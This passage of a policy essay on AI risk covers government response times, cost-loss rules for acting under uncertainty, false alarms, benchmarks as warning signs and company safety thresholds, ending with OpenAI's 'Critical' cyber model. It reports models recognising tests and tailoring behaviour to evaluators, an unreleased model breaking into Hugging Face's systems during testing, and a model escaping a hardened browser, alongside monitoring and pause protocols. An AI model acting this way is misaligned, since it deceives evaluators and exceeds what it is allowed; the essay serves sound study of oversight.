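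No government has all of this ready, and a smaller coalition would gain limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

National laws also depend on institutions that take time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for testing models before release, and notes that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The proposal relies on an industry of private assessors that would have to be created from scratch. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent,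 since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover. The White House AI task force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Developers can sign contracts by then, but competent audits will take longer.

If deciding takes D months and building takes B months, and building starts only after the decision, the response time is

R = D + B.

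If people build while others are still deciding, and have b months of building left when the alarm sounds, it falls to

R = max(D, b).

Suppose a legislature needs 12 months to decide and an agency then needs 18 months to build, for a total of 30 months. If AI's abilities double every 131 days, as METR estimates they have from 2023 onwards, the alarm would have to sound at about 1/125 of the dangerous level. If both start when the alarm sounds, the response takes 18 months and the alarm can sound at about 1/18 of that level. If the agency has finished building beforehand, only the 12 months of deciding remain, and an alarm at about 1/7 is early enough. If the legislature has also authorised an official to decide within a month, the alarm could sound as late as 85% of the dangerous level, though nobody should plan to rely on so small a margin.

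These numbers are made up apart from the doubling time, but they show why preparation is worth so much. A government can do a good deal of it before anyone has proved that AI is dangerous:

- It can register large data centres and track sales of advanced chips, which would also help it enforce its existing export controls.
- It can hire and train evaluators, and have them practise on models that nobody thinks dangerous.
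- It can require companies to be able to identify their users, so that an official who wants to restrict some of them doesn't have to cut off everyone.
- It can draft a treaty, and test inspection methods with a rival, before either is ready to sign.

It can also pass emergency powers in advance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This goes well beyond the June export order, which restricted only access. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have needed a final order and five renewals to hold a model back for 18 months. That is awkward but possible, so an emergency order could serve as a stopgap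 until a slower response was ready.

Under the same bill, licensed outside verifiers would have had to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But officials would have had 180 days to write the licensing rules. For perhaps the first six months, the Secretary, who could have stopped a model, would have depended mostly on developers for warnings.

A president could use standing powers against a company for political reasons. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards needn't slow an urgent order much if courts review it after it takes effect.

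Preparation can't create the political will to act, and it requires some itself, because a legislature has to pay for inspectors before it is frightened enough to want them. But a chip register is a far smaller request than a halt. People who doubt that AGI is near can support one as cheap insurance, much as people who don't expect a fire still pay for sprinklers.

A legal threshold can also go out of date while people wait. The July bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and authorised officials to raise that figure, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. A halt may also take longer to set up if governments delay. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed halt would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely AI chips are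 to spread and supply bottlenecks to loosen. Inspectors would then have more places to search and less time left to do it.

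## How certain must one be before raising the alarm?

An alarm at 1/125 of the dangerous level would give even a slow legislature time to respond, but whoever raised it would have little evidence to show a sceptic. Evidence usually gets stronger as a danger gets closer, so people who want to act early have to do so on weaker evidence and accept that the danger may not be real.

### The cost-loss rule

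Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose a fruit grower hears that there may be frost tonight. Heating the orchard costs C and saves the crop, and a frost without heating destroys a crop worth L. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the grower should heat the orchard whenever

p > C/L.

If C is 1 and L is 100, the grower should pay for heating at any probability above 1%. On most nights near that threshold there will be no frost, but the grower will still have made the right decision.

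A response to AI risk will seldom remove all of it. If e is the share of the risk that the response removes, acting costs C + p(1 − e)L on average, and the rule becomes

p > C/(eL).

With the same C and L, a response that removes half the risk is worthwhile above 2%. If delay reduces e to 0.05, the same response is worthwhile only above 20%, a threshold ten times as high. If the true probability is 30%, the early response is worth 14 after subtracting C (0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 1), and the late one is worth 0.5. Waiting to be sure before acting decisively, as many people feel they should, may leave little harm that can still be prevented.

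When the possible loss is human extinction, L is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Gowers had worried more about climate change than about AI, and he recently joined the advisory panel of an institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

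This is a good reason for mathematicians to spend some time on the problem. It is less useful for choosing between large policies, because nobody can measure a change of 0.1% in the risk, and supporters of opposite policies could each claim that theirs would produce one. A response can also make matters worse, for instance if a public warning starts a race to build AGI. In that case e is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify acting. It might be more useful to argue about e than about whether the risk is 5% or 20%.

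### The value of waiting

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence. The dilemma arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little evidence has its own risks. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

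The cost-loss rule can show how effective a later response must be to justify waiting. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and could learn for certain, by waiting, whether the danger is real. Acting now, with a response that costs 1 and halves the risk, has an expected net benefit of 4. Someone who waits would bear that cost only if the danger proved real, but the later response would still have to remove 41% of the risk for waiting to be worth as much as acting now.

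For a response that costs 4, the figure is only 14%. The more a response costs, the more people save by first finding out whether they need it. So governments should take cheap precautions, such as a chip register, early. They can sometimes delay expensive ones until the evidence improves, provided those precautions will still work by then.

Winter and Bullock similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate now, whatever they later decide to do with it. They warn that a government that acts too early may stifle innovation or get stuck with badly designed rules, while one that acts too late may no longer be able to do much. The worry about acting too early is fair, as the gaps in the EU's original proposal for its AI Act showed.

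Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may cause a disaster, after which some sectors won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that there will ever be one, so the best plan is to switch a few sectors first and the rest later.

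In their numerical example there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and half of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't go back. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, it takes almost 60. That seems backwards, but in the model a more capable technology also does more damage, and when growth is fast a short delay costs little in comparison with the benefits still to come. (The result applies only when the damage would be large. When it would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.)

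This model supports holding back the technology while society learns, so it doesn't give governments a reason to delay their response while the technology spreads.

The model also suggests that a few quiet years teach people very little. If μ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then after t years without one the probability has fallen to

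μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Three uneventful years then lower the probability from 20% to just under 18%, and twenty years lower it to about 8%. If a disaster would take only two years on average, three quiet years would lower the probability to 5%, which is much more reassuring. But if a disaster was coming, there was a 78% chance that it would strike during those three years.

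In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage they would do to others. The same omission distorts the cost-loss rule. If a company would bear the whole cost of a pause but only a tenth of the loss from a disaster, its threshold for pausing rises from a 2% chance of disaster to 20%. Its directors could agree with a regulator about all the facts and still rationally decide that it was too early to pause.

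Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the case for slow adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harms over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers the case where the harms show up only in use, so that adopting the technology more slowly also slows learning about them.

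Suppose, in Gans's two-period model, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If people learn nothing from using AI, they should adopt it when the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use reveals the truth and they can then abandon AI, the limit rises to about 39%, because early users gain information as well as the benefit. If they can't abandon it, they should adopt it fully at once only when the chance is below about 15%.

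Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess until people actually use the technology. Gans's argument works well for these, at least where people can reverse course. It isn't reassuring about an AI that escapes control, because people who learned of that danger by experiencing it couldn't reverse course.

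The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn from early use, which could justify trying a technology in a few sectors first. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes the case for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

Gans is also right that early regulation can itself do harm. He cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. His later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, because developers who expect to pay take possible harms into account. But that requires a working court and a defendant who can afford the damages, and neither would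 remain after a large enough catastrophe. The paper also describes how hard it is to change course late. People knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones, but only recently began to switch in significant numbers.

### Crying wolf

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule with a low threshold will raise many false alarms. Of fifty alarms raised when the probability is exactly 2%, about 49 will be false. The rule treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the possibility that people will stop listening.

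In 2022, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* said that crying wolf "isn't really a thing here". It argued that even if no catastrophe came within three years, AI would have changed society so obviously that people who had sounded the alarm would keep their credibility.

One reader answered that crying wolf "is always a thing". Many technologies change society, the reader said, and predicting such change is very different from predicting a 30% chance of catastrophe. The post also named no specific event that would show whether it was wrong, which left its author "baseball fields worth of wiggle room". The author still disagreed with the reader about the probabilities, but accepted the complaint about vagueness and gave it as a reason for retracting the call.

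The reader's complaint about scoring is strong. Anyone can score a forecast that has a clearly defined event and a deadline, but nobody can score a prediction that AI will be a big deal. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so that lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, somebody who said 30% scores 0.09 and a sceptic who said 1% scores 0.0001. If it does happen, they score 0.49 and 0.98. One forecast proves little, but a series would show whom to listen to.

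Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms make people stop listening, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters prove false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. This effect was about as large as that of lead time, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that forecasters could save lives by issuing more warnings to miss fewer tornadoes.

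Surveys disagree on whether people are less likely to act on tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But a county's false alarm record did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were, and people differed widely on what counted as one. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's false alarm record did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take it.

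The casualty figures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what people remember or will admit. However, areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure. False alarms probably do some harm, but none of these studies found that people stop responding altogether, as the villagers do in the fable.

The rule can take lost credibility into account. If K is what a false alarm costs in lost trust, the threshold becomes

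p > (C + K)/(eL + K).

With C at 1, eL at 50 and K at 5, the threshold for raising the alarm rises from 2% to about 11%. So the possibility of crying wolf justifies demanding somewhat more evidence, but nothing close to certainty.

K is probably harder to estimate for AI than for tornadoes. A tornado warning expires within hours, and everyone can then see whether a tornado came. A warning about AGI may never expire, and if people respond to it and prevent the disaster, it will look like a false alarm. But the people who give the warning have some control over K. A forecaster who says "10% within three years", names the event and asks for modest precautions loses much less by being wrong than one who announces that disaster is imminent.

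### Irving's case for acting before the disputes end

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and now holds that role at Resolution, a new research organisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects several unresolved debates about the most basic questions in AI. He expects these debates to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants people to pause AI development now, despite the uncertainty, rather than get distracted by difficult disputes.

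An unresolved question doesn't necessarily have even odds, though. If a catastrophe required three independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability would be 12.5%. If any one of the three were enough, it would be 87.5%. So how the open questions combine matters a good deal, even if nobody can answer them.

For many decisions, however, Irving is right that people needn't agree. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% and somebody who puts it at 50% are both well above a 2% threshold, so they can support the same precaution while still disagreeing about the risk. Irving and Yudkowsky, for example, would both like AI development to slow down, despite their disagreement about alignment. In gustaf's (2026) transcript of their August debate, *Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*, Yudkowsky suggests that current human institutions cannot align a superintelligence, and Irving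 raises a hand to signal strong disagreement.

The pause is a harder case because its downsides are much larger than those of a precaution such as a chip register. If they come to 10 on the scale used above and the pause removes half the risk, the threshold is 20%. Irving is far above that, but somebody at 5% is below it and has good reason to oppose a pause. These two need to settle part of their dispute, but they don't need to reach certainty or even agree. The second person would only need to move from 5% to a little over 20%.

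Whether evidence could do that in time depends on the dispute. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026) lists four skills that Irving thinks an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between AI agents. Researchers can test for some of these skills today, but other questions may have no answer until a superintelligence exists.

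| Dispute | What could settle it | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI hack or persuade well enough to be dangerous? | Tests on isolated networks and experiments with volunteers | Largely |
| How much is AI speeding up its own development? | Data that the companies already have | Yes, if they share it |
| Do models hide their intentions? | Catching one doing so | Only if the answer is yes |
| Will present safety methods work on AI much smarter than people? | Trying them on such an AI | Probably not |
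| When will such an AI arrive? | Its arrival | Probably not |

The second dispute is partly about secrecy, as the delay in Anthropic's figures showed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, agrees with Irving on the last dispute. It says there is a strong chance that nobody will know the timing until it is too late for governments to act.

When a model may be hiding its intentions, a failed test can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to suit what they think the evaluator wants. Suppose an honest model passes an honesty test 99% of the time, while a deceptive one, which usually recognises the test, passes 90% of the time.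 Starting from even odds, a pass lowers the probability that the model is deceptive only to 48%, while a failure raises it to 91%.

Fifty passes would be very reassuring if they were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so fifty passes may be worth little more than one. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. A test that models couldn't recognise would be especially valuable.

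Reed, who interviewed Irving for a podcast, reports that Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If he is right, a government that allows development to continue until somebody proves it dangerous might get that proof in time but can't count on it. A government that requires proof of safety before allowing development would probably still be waiting for it after three years, with development on hold.

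## Can a capability test serve as the alarm?

If proof of danger is likely to come too late, people need an earlier sign, and capability tests are an obvious candidate. Researchers can run them before anyone gets hurt, and everyone can see the scores. Some tests check for milestones, which are feats people expect to see on the way to AGI. Others check for a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has already said it will act.

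### Inventions that looked fifty years away

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky cited both cases in his 2017 essay to argue that a technology can feel as remote to its inventors two years before it arrives as it did decades earlier. Everyone else is even less likely to foresee it. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people in the field know, but most forecasters rely on how hard the problem seems to them.

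Fermi's forecast looks better in the physicist Leo Szilard's account. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, said he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. The estimate could have been reasonable even though the event happened, but it was a mistake to treat a 10% chance as negligible.

Wright may not have been far wrong either. Suppose the missing insight has a 2% chance of turning up in any given year. The expected wait is 1/0.02 = 50 years, and it stays at 50 years until the day somebody has the insight. Milestones help only if the work consists of steps that people can count. If k steps remain and each takes m years on average, the expected wait is k × m years, and each completed step shortens it by m years. Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows k for AGI, so after each breakthrough the field is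 about as uncertain as before.

Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, and many things that looked fifty years away really were. A forecasting competition gives better evidence. Jacob Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting* (2022) that professional forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the best system scored 50%. The same forecasters overestimated progress in making image classifiers robust to deliberate tampering, so they weren't too conservative about everything.

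The essay also describes a conference panel at which famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. Another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." AI then scored 50% to 60% on these, and within months a new result reached about 70%.

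Yudkowsky acknowledged that that forecast had not failed when he wrote. He cared more about the panel's silence. He thought people who can confidently rule out AGI for decades should already have a list of much smaller things they can rule out for two years, but the panel seemed to be thinking about the question for the first time.

### Four canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, did produce a list. In a 2020 article he proposed looking for "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground because bad air would kill them first. A critic reprinted the whole article with replies in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…”*. Etzioni rejected the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because a machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence. He rejected victories at games because human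 engineers had done most of the work of framing each problem. He suggested four other signs:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does who decides to learn to drive and then works on parallel parking.
- Cars that drive themselves as well as people do.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues as well as read scans.
- An assistant such as Alexa holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When Etzioni tried a Winograd schema on Alexa, it replied, "I don't know that one."

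Etzioni thought that when a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic agreed that a collapsed canary would be a good sign that human-level AI was near, but thought this made it foolish to wait for one, because preparing might take many years. The critic compared waiting to cutting the budget for pandemic preparedness until a local epidemic begins.

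The conversation canary died around 2023, when millions of people were discussing rich topics with ChatGPT. If AGI arrived in September 2026, as the head of Nvidia declared, the warning came less than four years ahead, about as long as the European Union took to go from proposing its AI Act to applying the first bans. If AGI is still decades away, Etzioni may have been right about how much time the warning would leave. Either way, hardly anyone treated fluent conversation as a signal to start building off-switches.

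People can still argue about the driving canary. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round the highway patrol (Fortune covered both in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Etzioni had specifically worried about atypical situations, so sceptics can cite these incidents against the optimists' crash figures. The doctor canary has no pass mark. The first canary is also hard to score, because AI assists with research but nobody at METR found the evaluations it designed useful.

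Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more careful way to choose warning signs. They ask experts to name important milestones and then work together on a diagram, with arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it makes many other advances possible. This method is better than one person's intuition, and it shows people where they disagree. It still relies on experts knowing which milestones depend on which others. Many would once have drawn an arrow from household common sense to advanced mathematics, but AI became capable of advanced mathematics first.

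### The bet of April 2022

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded within days to *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of them by a set deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030.

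Two people accepted, one staking $500 against $500 on the earlier date and the other $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu in December. Neither had strictly lost by then, but both would have, because AI had clearly reached two of the milestones by the first deadline, enough to decide the bets.

| Milestone | How it stood on 1 January 2026 |
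|---|---|
| Over 80% in every one of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Average scores passed 80% in 2023, but the condition as worded was probably unmet |
| A single training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of computing | Nowhere near 10³⁰; the cost condition is unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest APPS programming problems | Unclear, because developers had mostly moved on to harder tests |
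| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed | Nobody had shown it to the required standard |
| Tesla's self-driving making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla had not published the figures needed |

OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a 500-problem sample of MATH in September 2024, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. The MMLU condition may be impossible to meet honestly, because some of the test's questions are flawed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so a model that knew virology perfectly would probably score well below 80%. Barnett noted that some wrong programs could pass every check on APPS. By September 2025, OpenAI's models could solve all twelve problems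 from the world finals of the main university programming contest, so they had the programming ability regardless of how they scored on APPS.

Doing the dishes, which one of Yudkowsky's panellists had named years before, was still the safest item on the list. Barnett later thought it was the only one they had been right about. It is also the weakest indicator of danger. One reader of the offer imagined an AGI that runs every country on Earth but still can't do the dishes.

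The stakes are weaker evidence of anyone's beliefs than they seem. Someone who put up $1,500 to win $500 needed to be more than 75% sure of winning. The April call had put the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years at over 30%, so a reader could agree with it and sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. But Barnett also expected to lose the 2030 bet. A bettor who risks $500 to win $1,500 gains $500 on average even with a 50% chance of losing. Someone who thought the milestones would probably be met could therefore still bet publicly against short timelines.

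Readers also pointed out that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout. A loan fixes this, because the person who expects disaster gets the money now and repays it with interest if the world still exists on the agreed date. Besiroglu had suggested a series of two-year contracts, so that nobody would have to lock up money until 2030.

A few months after the offer, Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH, far above the previous published best of 6.9%. Barnett, who was on the losing side, then downloaded the problems for the first time and found many of them routine. He also learned that the earlier record belonged to a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small model. He mainly concluded that MATH was easier than it had looked, and the result moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. Yudkowsky had predicted this reply after every milestone. It was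 still a fair one, because Barnett estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated intuition.

After the concession, another reader argued that Barnett should accept the timeline in the original call, since the bet had tested it. Barnett disagreed. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with delays from wars, regulation and other causes still possible.

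The two sides had fixed the terms in detail, including the permitted rate of broken dishes and the blog post that would supply the average human unloading time. They had agreed what would count as reaching each milestone and who would then pay whom, but not what reaching it would show about AGI or what anyone besides the bettors should do. The lack of such agreement is the main reason people have so rarely treated a milestone as an alarm. A sceptic who hasn't said beforehand what a result would mean can decide afterwards that it means little, and will often have a good reason to.

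### How much notice recent tests gave

Even if people agreed in advance to treat a certain test score as the alarm, they would still need a test on which scores rise slowly enough to leave time to act. Scores on recent tests have risen quickly.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments that the player has to work out without instructions. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and that the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

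But the perfect score came on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. A law that took effect at 90% would have been triggered under the first set-up but not the second, and its drafters would have had to choose between them before either result existed.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score had doubled about four times, or about once every three months. If it doubled at a steady rate, it passed 10% in the spring of 2026. A government that had resolved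 to act at 10% would have had about six months before the score reached 40%.

These figures probably exaggerate how suddenly the underlying abilities appeared. Designers of a new benchmark pick tasks that current models fail, so a first score near zero partly reflects that choice and is weak evidence of how far the models are from passing. Developers also work hard on whichever test is popular. But the same features make benchmarks poor alarms. While models score near zero, nobody can tell whether they are one year from success or ten. Once they score near 100%, the test can't measure further progress. The useful period between these two points has lately lasted about a year, and most responses that could bind a whole industry take longer.

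### Thresholds at three companies

Capability thresholds lead to action in a way that milestones don't, because developers tie them to protections through if-then commitments. The three leading American developers all have such commitments, and each leaves a margin below the dangerous level in its own way.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company replaced its four risk ratings with two thresholds in April 2025. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that models at either threshold need safeguards before release, and that Critical models also need them during development.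 An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides.

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. That definition is demanding and fairly close to the harm itself, so OpenAI relies on early planning to leave time to act. In late 2025 it reported that its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would now prepare "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This was a sensible precaution, since OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

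In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind builds a margin into the test by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. The alert should go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and that the company had sped up its work on protections as a result.

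How wide should such a margin be? If a company tests every t months and needs R months to put protections in place, the alert has to sound at a fraction

f = 2^(−(t + R)/d)

of the critical level, where d is again the doubling time. With tests every three months, three months of preparation and a doubling time of four months, f is about 35%. If the doubling time falls to two months, f is 12.5%. A company that set its margin in a slower year and never revised it would be late without having broken any of its own rules.

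The earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, set a looser margin. The company could keep its ordinary protections only while a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anyone who wanted to keep those protections therefore had to show that the model was far enough away.

### A precaution in May 2025

A model crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the company tested Claude Opus 4, it could not show either that the model had crossed this threshold or that it was safely below it. On 22 May 2025 it released the model under its stricter protections as a precaution, and explained the decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025).

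The protections were narrow and changed nothing for most customers. Classifiers scanned conversations for help with such weapons and blocked it, and limits on outgoing data made it harder for a thief to copy the model's weights. Anthropic could act on weak evidence because the downsides were fairly small, as the cost-loss rule would recommend, and because it had built most of the protections beforehand.

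Anthropic later admitted that the decision achieved little as an alarm for anyone else. A company that can't rule out a danger has a good enough reason to put a filter on its own product, but a rival can accept that reasoning and reply that its own tests do rule the danger out.

### "Critical" in August 2026

Fifteen months later, OpenAI had a much stronger case. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra, a model still in development, had done so well on tests over the previous few days that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it reached this conclusion, and outsiders have seldom learned of a dangerous ability so soon.

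The framework required safeguards during development, and OpenAI tightened them at once. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, and encrypted and guarded its weights more closely. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would work with government agencies on testing. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard.

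Eleven days later, a "significant number" of tasks were still waiting to move to secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

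OpenAI began the two-week pause after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so the threshold does not explain the whole response. OpenAI was already rebuilding its defences when Astra's results came in, and outsiders can't tell how firmly it would have acted on those results alone.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended browser and take over the underlying computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards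 sufficient for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers, and the model went on sale two days later.

The release came 27 days after the warning. OpenAI had never promised a longer pause, though the word "Critical" might suggest one. It had promised safeguards, and by its own account it supplied them, at some cost. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and further filters backed up the refusals. Deciding whether this is enough for a model that can break into well-defended systems takes judgement, and OpenAI made that decision about its own product.

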